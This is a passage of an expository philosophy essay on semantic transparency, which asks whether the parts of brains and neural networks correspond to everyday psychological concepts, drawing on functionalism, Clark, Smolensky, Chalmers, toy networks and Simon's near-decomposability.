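# Semantic transparency: why the parts of neural systems resist description in everyday psychological terms

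## Functional roles, everyday psychology and the parts of a neural system

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and feelings, while neuroscientists and engineers explain brains and artificial neural networks by what their parts do. Philosophers call a system semantically transparent when the roles of its parts correspond closely to everyday psychological terms. Most of the systems that interest philosophers seem not to be transparent, for reasons that come from the philosophy of mind, neuroscience and the study of artificial networks.

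The everyday explanation "she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain" mentions one belief but relies on other mental states that it leaves out. The belief leads to taking the umbrella only in someone who also wants to stay dry. Gene, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), also believes that it is going to rain, but he enjoys singing in the rain and leaves his umbrella at home. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, states the general pattern that someone who wants a certain outcome, and believes that a certain action is the only way to bring it about, will perform that action, other things being equal.

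That pattern can be described without mentioning a brain. But if the belief helps to move her arm towards the umbrella stand, something in her head presumably has that effect. It might be a single nerve cell, a pattern of activity across millions of them, or only the brain as a whole.

### Functional roles and functionalism

A thing's functional role is what causes it and what it causes in the system it belongs to. Older household thermostats, for example, contain a strip of two metals, usually brass and iron. The metals expand by different amounts when they warm up (Indiana Public Media, 2019), which bends the strip and lets it work as a switch. The strip's role in a heating system is roughly to bend one way when the temperature falls, which closes a circuit and starts the furnace, and to bend back when the temperature rises. An electronic sensor could play the same role without containing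 any brass. Many familiar words pick things out by their functional role. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) gives the example of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that a psychological description of a thermostat may be instructive but is false. On that description, the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it warmer, and so closes the switch. A single mechanism explains everything this description was meant to explain, because the switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. Bennett judges differently of an animal that runs, climbs, digs and swims to get food, prompted by many kinds of sights, smells and sounds. No single mechanism is likely to explain all of those episodes, and "it wants food"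 identifies something they have in common. Christopher Peacocke objected that this test would deny real goals to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts that result for a creature in which one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, and he thinks most people share this intuition.

Functionalism about the mind is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its functional role, meaning its causal relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. The state's physical makeup does not matter as long as it plays that role.

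Block illustrates the idea with a machine that has two internal states, S1 and S2, and one possible input, a "1".

| | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input "1" | outputs "Odd", goes to S2 | outputs "Even", goes to S1 |

If the machine starts in S1, its output always tells an observer whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. What, then, is S1? It might be a position of some gears or a voltage in a circuit, and the table does not settle which. In Block's analysis everything there is to S1 lies in its relations:

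x is in S1 if and only if there are two states P and Q such that (a) anything in P that receives a "1" outputs "Odd" and goes into Q, (b) anything in Q that receives a "1" outputs "Even" and goes into P, and (c) x is in P.

The definition mentions only inputs, outputs and the existence of suitable states. Functionalists hope to define pain and belief in the same way. On this approach, believing that it will rain is partly a matter of being disposed to take an umbrella if one also wants to stay dry, so Gene is not a problem for it. The drawback is that no mental state can be defined on its own, because each is defined partly by its links to others, such as the link between belief and desire.

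Block points out that if someone shouts "one" twice at a bucket of water, we can afterwards pair the bucket's physical condition at the first shout with S1, its condition at the second with S2, and the heat it gave off with the outputs. This does not make the bucket a counter, because a state that plays the role must also satisfy the conditionals implicit in the table, including those about inputs that never came. For the same reason, a correlation between a brain state and an outside event is not enough to show that the state plays a functional role.

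The role of S1 can be put in plain English as "an even number so far". Roles in two-state machines are easy to describe this way. It is much less clear whether anything in a head has a role that can be described as neatly, and the answer depends partly on how much one counts as everyday psychological language.

### Folk psychology

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, feelings and the like. The philosopher Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, treats the concepts of belief, desire and emotion as the core, and includes any other concept used mainly in combination with them to explain what people do. Philosophers have often narrowed the practice to propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or hope towards something that can be true or false. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, objects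 that this leaves out much, including emotions, character traits, the stories people tell about one another and the norms they hold one another to. We could explain why someone took an umbrella by saying "she is a cautious person" or "she was worried about her new coat". This breadth matters when looking for matches in the brain, because a part that corresponds to no belief might still correspond to a fear.

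How people do this is disputed. On one account, they apply a theory of how mental states produce action. On another, they simulate. For example, a driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead works out what she would do in that car, and expects its driver to brake and swerve. Morton thinks people probably mix the two. He is confident that they do not rely on an explicit theory learned in words, because nobody can state such a theory in enough detail to determine, for instance, when a stronger motive will override a weaker one.

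David Lewis proposed treating the platitudes of folk psychology as if they formed a scientific theory, and taking the functional role of each mental state from that theory. Other functionalists, called psychofunctionalists, take the roles from experimental psychology instead. The difference affects what counts as a match between a brain state and a role, because a brain state might play a role that experimental psychologists recognise but that has no name in ordinary speech.

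Philosophers also disagree about how much folk psychology claims about the inside of the head. Taken at face value, the explanation "because she believed it would rain" cites an inner cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), Daniel Dennett treats such statements as a rough and useful way to predict what a system will do. Egan takes a middle position. She accepts that ordinary speakers take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour, but argues that they have no view about how those causes are built. Part of her evidence is that children can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, although nothing suggests that they have any idea of the machinery. Egan does allow one kind of discovery to count against attributing beliefs to a system. If Martians moved a robot's limbs and speech organs by remote control, its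 behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own, however human it looked.

### Classical systems and connectionist networks

Two designs for a thinking machine differ greatly in how their parts might work. One, the classical system, applies rules to symbols. Its designers decide what each symbol stands for, and a program determines which symbols the system writes, moves or deletes next. In the umbrella case, a classical program might keep RAIN-LIKELY in a list of things it treats as true and STAY-DRY in a list of goals, with a rule that produces the action TAKE-UMBRELLA when both entries are present. If a programmer found RAIN-LIKELY in memory and deleted it, the rule would no longer produce that action. Not every symbol in such a program would resemble a belief. A loop counter, for example, would not, even though its designer can say that it stands for the number of times the loop has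 run.

Some philosophers, most notably Jerry Fodor, have proposed that human thought works in this way, using an inner code often called the language of thought. In Egan's example, believing that Clinton is a Democrat is standing in a particular computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. If the proposal were right, a scientist who could read the code would find people's beliefs in it, or at least the beliefs they were using at the time.

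A connectionist network contains no such list. It consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, another number, which fixes how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one. A negative weight makes the sender reduce the receiver's activation. To compute its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

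activation = *f*(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Suppose a unit receives activations of 0.9 and 0.4 through weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, and one common choice of *f*, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns it into about 0.8. Every unit does much the same arithmetic, and a network that reads aloud differs from one that sorts photographs mainly in its weights.

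Units usually come in layers. Input units take their activations from outside the network, output units carry the result, and the hidden layers between them consist of hidden units. Training sets the weights, usually by a method called backpropagation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates this method with a network that sorts pictures of faces into male and female. Each input unit receives the brightness of one pixel, and each category has one output unit. The weights start at random values. A training program presents a picture whose category is known, compares the two outputs with the correct ones, works backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network may sort the training pictures correctly, and often new ones too.

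The training examples specify the correct behavior only for the output units. The hidden units end up with whatever weights reduced the error.

The role of a network's hidden units can be hard to put into words. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds, learned to distinguish vowels from consonants, but no single unit stood for either category. Each category had its own pattern of activity across all the hidden units, which researchers call a distributed encoding. In a local encoding, one unit stands for one thing. In Egan's example, activity in a unit for "dog" always triggers activity in a unit for "fur", so the two units and their connection might be taken for the belief that all dogs have fur. Such networks exist, but beliefs are hard to find mainly in networks with distributed encodings.

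A network can imitate the circuits of an ordinary computer, so the contrast between classical systems and networks is not absolute. Some connectionists think that the brain runs a symbolic program on neural hardware in this way. If so, someone who looked only at the units and weights would miss the symbols, which would appear only in a more abstract description of the same system.

### Neurons and the parts of a system

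Connectionist units are simplified neurons. A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along a fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* sets out a simplified mathematical treatment in which firing rates correspond to activations and the strengths of synapses correspond to weights. A neuron's firing rate depends on the sum of its weighted inputs and on its previous state. Learning changes the strengths of the synapses.

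Connectionist models resemble brains only in part. Most ignore the differences between kinds of neuron and the effects of hormones, and nobody has shown that the brain contains the backward connections that backpropagation would seem to need. A finding about artificial networks can therefore at most suggest a hypothesis about brains, which needs support from recordings of neural activity.

Both kinds of system offer parts of several sizes to which a researcher might assign a role. "Component" serves here for any of them.

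| In a brain | Nearest counterpart in an artificial network | What a role would concern |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Weight | How strongly one cell or unit affects another |
| Neuron | Unit | What raises or lowers one firing rate or activation, and what follows from that |
| Population of neurons | Direction in activation space | A pattern of activity across many cells or units |
| Region | Layer | What a large block of cells or units contributes to a task |

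Activation space has one axis for each unit in a group, so the activations of the whole group at one moment are a single point in it. A direction in this space is a particular way for the activations to change together, such as one unit's activation rising while another's falls by half as much. A direction that matters need not line up with any single unit. The bottom row of the table is the loosest of the four comparisons, because a brain region has many kinds of cell and exchanges many signals with other regions, while a layer in a simple network passes its activity one way.

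Whether the parts of a network have describable roles can depend on the size of the parts examined. In NETtalk, no single hidden unit detects vowels, but patterns across the whole hidden layer distinguish vowels from consonants. A claim that the parts have no describable role therefore applies only to parts of a particular size, and parts of another size may have one.

The umbrella example raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether any component of the woman's brain, of whatever size, has a role that matches "believes it will rain", or whether only a large and shifting collection of components has that role. This question is empirical, and recordings and experiments bear on it. The second is conceptual and remains even if the match is good. It asks whether a component can believe anything, or whether only the whole person can. We can describe the role of S1 in Block's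 machine exactly in English, but it would still be odd to say that S1 thinks the count is even. The third question is practical. If everyday terms fail for the parts, for either reason, how should a scientist describe what a component reliably does?

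## What semantic transparency means

Whether some part of the woman's brain matches "believes it will rain" depends on what counts as a match. In *Microfunctionalism*, from his book *Microcognition* (1989), the philosopher Andy Clark introduced the term "semantically transparent" for systems whose parts do match such descriptions.

### Clark's definition

A system is semantically transparent in Clark's sense if a description of what the whole system thinks, wants and does, in everyday concepts, maps neatly onto a description of the inner items it computes with and what each item does. The umbrella program, with its symbols RAIN-LIKELY and STAY-DRY, is a clear example. In everyday terms, it expects rain, wants to stay dry and therefore takes the umbrella. Someone who knew only this could guess fairly well what is in its memory.

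A system without such a mapping is opaque, even if nothing in it is hidden. An engineer can print out every weight of a network and still find no item that corresponds to expecting rain.

Clark uses the term to contrast two research strategies. Classical cognitive science, as he describes it, treats the mind as a manipulator of "chunky, quite high-level, symbols". Its model builders start from the concepts people use to describe a task and write symbols for them, so the symbols match the concepts by design. Connectionists let many simple units interact and deliberately do not require any unit to correspond to a concept that people use.

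Clark thinks connectionism changes which functional roles matter but does not refute functionalism, and he calls the resulting view microfunctionalism. On this view, mental states still depend on the roles of inner states, but those roles do not map neatly onto the ones that everyday psychology picks out. In a passage reproduced in course notes from Rutgers University, Clark imagines a formal description detailed enough to specify the internal state transitions, for example as mathematical relations between simple processing units. An ordinary functionalist account of the belief that it will rain mentions the desire to stay dry. A microfunctionalist account might mention that unit 212 adds seven-tenths of unit 40's activation to its sum, and continue for thousands of lines without mentioning rain. Functionalists then have to explain what makes this an account of a belief.

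### Below the level of concepts

A year before Clark's book appeared, *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) made a similar distinction between two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task. At the subconceptual level, the numerical variables of a connectionist model stand for features finer than those concepts. Smolensky places this level between symbolic models and models of real neurons, so a connectionist unit need not correspond to a neuron.

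Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, quotes the hypothesis that Smolensky treats as the cornerstone of the subsymbolic approach. According to this hypothesis, the "intuitive processor" (roughly, whatever carries out skilled and unreflective thinking) has no "complete, formal, and precise" description at the conceptual level. A rough description in everyday terms could still predict what someone will do most of the time. Smolensky denies only that such a description could be made both exact and complete.

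The standard example is a network of Smolensky's that represents various scenes involving coffee. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that this network has no single way to represent coffee, because every representation of it is biased by the scene. The small invented network below shows how this can happen. Each row is one unit, and a 1 means the unit is active.

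| Unit responds to | Cup of coffee | Empty cup | Jar of ground coffee | Empty jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid against porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry brown grains against glass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screw lid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One way to find the network's representation of coffee is to subtract its representation of an empty container from its representation of a full one. For the cup, this leaves the burnt smell and the hot liquid against porcelain. For the jar, it leaves the burnt smell and the dry grains against glass. The two results share only the smell, which burnt toast would also produce. A classical program would use the same symbol COFFEE in both cases. All five units have plain English descriptions, but no unit or fixed group of units corresponds to the everyday concept of coffee.

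Stich also describes a more extreme case from Clark's later work. Jeffrey Elman built a network that receives a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. Its internal representation of a word includes so much context that each occurrence of the word has a different representation.

Chalmers distinguishes symbolic from connectionist systems by whether the items a system computes with are also the items that carry meaning. In a symbolic program they are. His example is a description of a circus in the programming language LISP, with entries such as (ELEPHANT CLYDE) and (LOCATION BIG-TOP). The program moves the symbol CLYDE from list to list, and the same symbol refers to the elephant. A connectionist network computes with nodes and connections, which in his view have no meaning individually. Patterns of activity across many nodes have meaning, but the network's rules apply one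 level below those patterns. If an observer describes the network only in terms of its meaningful patterns, it will often seem to follow no rules at all.

For Chalmers, this difference lies in how a system uses its representations, not in its hardware or programming style. He points out that connectionist models are still connectionist when they run as ordinary programs on ordinary computers, as they usually do. He also counts some models without neuron-like units as subsymbolic, including those of Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter.

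Smolensky gives a single variable a meaning finer than any everyday concept, while Chalmers denies that a single node represents anything by itself. The invented coffee network fits Smolensky's account. The hidden units of NETtalk fit Chalmers's account better, because only whole patterns across them separated vowels from consonants. On both accounts, the items that the system computes with do not match everyday concepts.

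### Two networks with the same behaviour

A network of four or five units can show that a system's behaviour does not determine whether it is transparent. Suppose an artificial animal has one input for food, *f*, and one for threat, *t*, each between 0 and 1. Its output is *f* − 2*t*, so threat counts twice as much as food. The animal approaches when the output is positive and retreats when it is negative.

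Network A has two hidden units, and their activations are simply *f* and *t*. Network B has two hidden units with these activations:

p = (f + t)/√2

q = (t − f)/√2

Its output is (−p − 3q)/√2. Substituting the definitions of p and q gives [−(f + t) − 3(t − f)]/2, which simplifies to f − 2t. With food alone, p is 1/√2 and q is −1/√2, so the output is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. With threat alone, p and q are both 1/√2, so the output is (−1 − 3)/2 = −2.

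| Situation | A's hidden units (f, t) | B's hidden units (p, q) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food alone | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Threat alone | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The units of A have obvious names, "food here" and "threat here", but B's units are harder to name. "Danger" is a poor name for q, which is 0 both in an empty field and when a predator stands next to a meal. "Excitement" doesn't suit p well either, because p rises equally for food and for threat, and its own effect on the output is always to push the animal towards retreat.

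Networks A and B behave identically when intact, but damaging them reveals that their parts have different functional roles. If the threat unit in A stops working, the output becomes f, and the animal walks up to food even when a threat is beside it. An observer would naturally say that it no longer notices threats. If q stops working in B, the output becomes −(f + t)/2, and the animal retreats from both food and threats at a strength of 0.5. If p stops working instead, the output becomes 1.5f − 1.5t, and the animal approaches food more strongly but stands still when food and threat are both present. No everyday phrase describes what the animal has lost when either p or q fails.

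B is one of infinitely many such networks. If f and t are the axes of a graph, p and q are the coordinates of the same point on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too, because the output weights can undo the rotation. But each hidden unit responds to a single input only when the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

This freedom depends on the units being linear, meaning that each passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Most artificial networks use nonlinear units. A common kind outputs 0 when its sum is negative and passes on positive sums unchanged. Using such units changes nothing in A, since f and t are never negative. In B, food alone gives q a sum of −0.71, which the unit turns into 0, so the output falls from 1 to −0.5 and the animal retreats from its food.

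Changing the output weights cannot fix B. The only weights that give the right answers for food alone and for threat alone are √2 for p and −3√2 for q. But when both are present, p is √2 and q is 0, so the output is 2, whereas A gives −1. The choice of axes therefore matters in a network with nonlinear units, because each unit cuts off negative values along its own axis. Nonlinearity does not guarantee that these axes correspond to food and threat, or to anything else with a name.

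### What transparency is not

An observer can recover both inputs from B's hidden units, since f = (p − q)/√2 and t = (p + q)/√2. Researchers call a quantity decodable when they can calculate it from a system's activity. Decodability is not enough for transparency, because the system may not use the quantity. Suppose B had an extra hidden unit that copied the colour of the food and had an outgoing weight of zero. An observer could read the colour from it perfectly, but the animal would behave the same way towards a red berry and a green one. Similarly, a good enough program can detect a face from the pixels of a photograph, but no pixel has the role of recognising one.

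A part can also have a meaning that isn't an everyday one. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark uses a distinction by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland between two ways of assigning content. Assigning translational content means mapping a whole system of inner representations onto a human language and translating them systematically. Calibrational content requires only that a state repeatedly and reliably indicate some feature, which is then its content, just as a certain height of red alcohol in a thermometer means 0°C. An opaque part can easily have calibrational content. The content of q, for example, is exactly the amount by which threat exceeds food, divided by √2. Clark expects many inner states to have "alien" contents, unrelated to the items of everyday psychology. Some may concern only the state of another part of the brain.

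Stich complains that Clark and other supporters of connectionism constantly call things representations without explaining what they mean. He says they give no systematic account of which parts of a network represent, when in training representation begins, or when a network misrepresents something. Stich also cites William Ramsey's suspicion that the notion of representation explains nothing in connectionist theories. If Ramsey is right, the parts of these networks may have no content at all, not even an unfamiliar kind. They would still be opaque, since a part without content cannot match an everyday concept.

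A match also does not show that a system really has beliefs. Clark discusses Paul Churchland's network that sorts objects into mines and rocks, and agrees that it is too simple to believe that a mine is in front of it. He adds that a classical program that could only sort signals into mines and rocks would raise the same doubts, even if its symbols were clearly labeled.

A system can be transparent without giving each everyday state its own location. Clark considers a network in which a distinctive region of activation space represents that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. Such a region is a range of overall patterns, not a physical place, and each pattern might involve many units spread across the network. The state would still closely match an everyday description, whereas q, a single unit in a single place, matches none. Clark himself doubts that single networks will turn out to encode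 such familiar contents. He thinks that everyday descriptions refer at best to global properties of systems made of many networks, each of which handles an unexpected fragment of a task. On that view, an observer would not find a belief in any one place or as a neat pattern inside one subsystem.

Philosophers also call a tool "transparent" when its user stops noticing it, a sense that has nothing to do with the tool's inner parts. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, give the familiar example of a skilled carpenter who attends to the job and not the hammer. Clark added to this confusion of terms in 2003 by calling technologies transparent when they fit their users so well that they become almost invisible in use, and opaque when they keep causing them trouble. A phone can be transparent in this sense while running a network whose units have no everyday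 description, and a clumsy old program might be opaque even though every symbol in it is clearly labelled.

### Degrees, and the choice of components

Clark's definition requires a neat mapping, and mappings can be more or less neat. The language of thought would provide the neatest. Egan explains that its inner states would occur when the corresponding beliefs occur and would also share the structure of those beliefs, so scientific explanations of thinking would follow everyday ones step by step. A system would match less fully if its parts correlated with beliefs but lacked this structure, or if it had parts for food and threat but none for hunger.

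Rotating A's axes produces the cases in between. After a rotation of 5 degrees, the units' activations would be about 0.996f + 0.087t and −0.087f + 0.996t, and most people would still call them a food unit and a threat unit. At 45 degrees nobody would, but there is no exact angle at which the names stop applying.

The choice of components matters at least as much. B's individual units are opaque, but its activation space has a direction for food, along which p rises and q falls by the same amount. Moving 1 along this direction raises the output by 1. Along another direction, p and q rise together, and moving 1 along it lowers the output by 2, as a threat does. If directions count as components, B is as transparent as A.

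Patterns can have an orderly meaning in larger networks too. In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, Chalmers describes a network that classifies animals, in which the patterns for cats and dogs are closer together than those for cats and elephants. That ordering is easy to describe in everyday words, even if no single unit is.

A sceptic might object that this makes transparency too easy to achieve, because a clever enough choice of components would find RAIN-LIKELY in anything. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, answers a similar worry about computation. To say that a physical system carries out a computation, one divides its state into components and maps each onto a part of the computation. Chalmers finds it natural to require that each component occupy its own region of the system, but he allows that there may be alternatives,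 and he holds that no single computation is "the" one a system performs. The mapping must still get the causal relations right for every possible state, including those that never occur, and Block's bucket of water failed this requirement. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, imposes at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions, and extremely few physical systems meet them all.

The same requirement constrains the search for everyday roles. B's food direction qualifies because changes along it affect the output in the same way food does, regardless of what else is happening. Once an investigator has chosen a set of components, whether they match everyday roles is a matter of fact.

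Choosing better components does not always make a network semantically transparent. In the coffee example, the patterns left by the cup and by the jar point in directions 60 degrees apart, so coffee has no single direction of its own. Both kinds of coffee score 1.22 on the direction halfway between the two, and burnt toast scores 0.82, so an investigator could distinguish coffee from burnt toast with a cut-off at 1. But this shows only that an observer can decode coffee from the network. For the direction to have the role of the everyday concept, a later part of the network would have to respond to it.

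## Why a learned or evolved system is unlikely to have transparent parts

The umbrella program has a symbol for rain because a programmer put it there. Nobody chose the parts of a brain or decided what each hidden unit of a trained network would respond to. There are four reasons to think that parts produced by evolution or learning will mostly be opaque.

### Selection acts on the whole system

1. Learning and natural selection keep changes that improve the behaviour of the whole system.
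2. Many different arrangements of parts produce equally good behaviour.
3. Only a few of those arrangements have parts that match everyday concepts.
4. So a learned or evolved system will probably not have one of those few arrangements, unless something else favours them.

Networks A and B illustrate the second premise. Both compute *f* − 2*t*, so a training method that checked only the output would not favor A for having units with obvious names.

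Clark describes a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which a part lost its everyday role without harming the whole. Each simulated organism had one network that produced actions and another that rated situations as good or bad, and the organism used these ratings to adjust its behaviour. Early in evolution, the rating network classed being near a predator as bad, but much later it classed the same situation as good. The organisms stayed fit, at least for a time, because the action network was by then so well adapted that it always kept them from staying near predators for long. Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding. Anyone watching such an organism would say that it disliked predators, even though its rating network now classed being near them as good.

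In another simulation, by Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi, evolution produced a part whose role is hard to name. Each of 100 organisms had two networks, a "teacher" and a "student", which both received the angle and distance of the nearest food. The teacher sent target movements to the student, which learned by backpropagation to produce them. After 5,000 moves, the twenty organisms that had eaten the most each produced five offspring, which inherited their parent's starting weights with four random changes.

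After about 200 generations the organisms ate very successfully, but the student networks were still useless at birth. The teachers did not contain the full solution either, since a teacher that controlled movement directly at birth did worse than its student after learning. Yet when Nolfi and Parisi randomised a student's starting weights, the organism failed to learn. The original weights had given the student a good place to start learning from that particular teacher, which Clark points out is a fact about the relation between two networks and not about food.

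A critic can object that the third premise counts arrangements as if learning picked one at random. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open it. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because a burglar can set one dial at a time. Learning might likewise favour parts that it can improve separately. But such feedback, like the click, would show only that something works, so it would favour parts with separate jobs whether or not those jobs had everyday names.

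### Abilities consist of operations unlike themselves

1. If an explanation of an ability gives the same ability to a part, it still has to explain how the part does it.
2. A finite system cannot contain an endless series of such parts within parts.
3. So at some depth the explanation must rely on operations to which the concept for the whole ability does not apply.

An explanation of how the woman recognises rain clouds must eventually include a step that is not itself recognition of clouds, such as a comparison of two brightnesses. Saying that a region of her brain recognises them does not explain how that region does so.

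In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) apply similar reasoning to concepts to argue against Jerry Fodor's view that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate. Fodor argued in part that most concepts cannot be defined in terms of simpler concepts and therefore have no internal structure. Rule and Piantadosi agree that the search for definitions has had little success, but deny that concepts therefore lack structure. If the mind is a computation, they argue, then concepts are computations too, and a concept with no simpler concepts inside it must still decompose into simpler computations. For example, a character of text on a computer consists of bits, none of which is a character.

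Their most extreme example is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares. At each step, a square's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover all the combinations. One of them turns a black square white if both its neighbours are black. With a suitable starting row, this system can carry out any computation that a computer can. So if the concept DACHSHUND is a computation, some pattern of squares expresses it, although no individual square has anything to do with dogs.

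Rule and Piantadosi leave it to experiments to determine which simple computations the mind uses. They also argue that DOG and CAT must differ internally, because otherwise the mind could not tell them apart. This argument is less convincing, because two units in a network can be identical except for their connections, like Egan's units for "dog" and "fur". Rule and Piantadosi would reply that the structure that matters is then the unit together with its connections. But for a functionalist, those connections could give a unit the role of a concept even if it had no relevant inner structure.

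The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't say at what level everyday concepts stop applying. The umbrella program satisfies all the argument's premises. A computer stores RAIN-LIKELY as bits, and no single bit has anything to do with rain, but the program is still transparent at the level of its symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related objection to Smolensky in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Classical theorists had long analysed concepts into finer features, in fields from phonetics to vision, so the existence of such features does not favour connectionism. The argument therefore shows only that every system is opaque at some level, which might be far below the one that interests psychologists.

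### One everyday state, many subsystems

Clark's fragmentation argument concerns larger parts, such as whole networks or brain regions. It can be set out as follows:

1. People ascribe a state such as knowing a person only to a system with a wide range of skills.
2. In systems like us, many subsystems share the work behind those skills, and each handles a fragment that everyday psychology does not pick out.
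3. So no one subsystem has the role of knowing the person.

Someone who knows her neighbour can recognise his face and voice, remember his name, and guess what he would like for his birthday. A device that could only match photographs of him to a name would not know him in the ordinary sense. Clark concludes that a system may have to be fragmented, with no single part doing the whole job, to produce the complex behaviour we require before we seriously describe it in everyday psychological terms.

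But the first premise does not imply the second. One record of the neighbour, stored in one place, could in principle serve all of these skills, as a single symbol does in a classical program. Clark's evidence that brains work differently comes from patients with brain damage. He quotes the Churchlands' remark that damage to isolated brain areas causes "isolated and often very curious cognitive deficits". In the clinical studies he cites, knowledge of persons, recognition of faces and identification of everyday objects each divide into abilities that a patient can lose separately, a pattern psychologists call dissociation. Some people with brain damage, for instance, can no longer recognise familiar faces but still recognise the same people by their voices. If both abilities relied on a single record, damage to it should affect both.

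Clark calls this evidence partial and preliminary, and there are two reasons for caution. First, some dissociations only divide an everyday ability into narrower ones that also have everyday names, such as recognising faces and recognising voices. Second, what a patient loses may not reliably show what the damaged part did. In network B, the animal retreats from food when unit q stops working. An observer might infer that q was the part for approaching food, although q's activation was lower when food was present.

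Clark mentions a suggestion by David Van Essen and colleagues that the brain contains "control neurons", which adjust the connections between other groups of neurons so that information reaches the right place at the right time. Such a neuron would have a clear job, but not one that everyday psychology mentions. Recordings are needed to find out whether many neurons are like this. Clark does not think that fragmentation discredits everyday psychology, which in his view describes the skills of whole people.

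### Parts that serve several tasks

1. A system with a limited number of parts can often do more if it uses the same part in several tasks.
2. The vocabulary of any one task describes only what the part contributes to that task.
3. So no single task's vocabulary describes the part's whole role.

Large language models contain clear examples of reuse. Most are transformers, a design that includes attention heads, components that move information around the network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads, which copy material from the input largely regardless of its content. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model uses such heads together with components that detect repeated words and others that suppress them, and it produces "Mary". Researchers have found circuits recurring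 in different tasks and languages. A description based on this sentence alone, such as "the heads find out who receives a drink", would make no sense there.

"Copying" is a clear description, though, and reuse can make a part's job easier to identify. A symbol for rain could appear in a rule about umbrellas and another about washing lines and mean the same in both. The argument from reuse works only if some parts contribute different things to different tasks. Neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables, may be examples, and so may units in networks that encode more features than they have units. Without such cases, the argument shows only that the right description of a part may be more general than any one task suggests.

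### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon gives one reason to expect more orderly parts when he asks why complex systems so often consist of subsystems that themselves contain subsystems. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so he loses only the group he is working on when he is interrupted.

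Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* each time a watchmaker tries to add a part. The average number of attempts he needs to add *n* parts in a row is then

[(1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1]/*p*

If *p* is 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 attempts for each of his 111 groups, or roughly 1,170 in total, so he is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000, and study questions published at MIT credit Nancy Lynch with noticing the error in his calculation, which was only a factor of two. Simon didn't take the number seriously, since the model's assumptions are unrealistic. He concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex systems we find should be built from such forms.

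Simon calls many of these systems nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of a subsystem interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will be nearly equal after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at almost the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

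If brains were nearly decomposable, neuroscientists could work out what each subsystem does without tracking every cell outside it. Simon notes that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong interactions over long distances, so a subsystem of the brain might not be a compact region. The brain could still be nearly decomposable into groups of widely separated cells.

But parts that are easy to separate may not match everyday concepts. The two hidden units of network B do not affect each other, and each adds its own share to the output. This makes the network about as decomposable as a network can be, yet neither unit matches an everyday concept.

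### Modules that evolve when goals change

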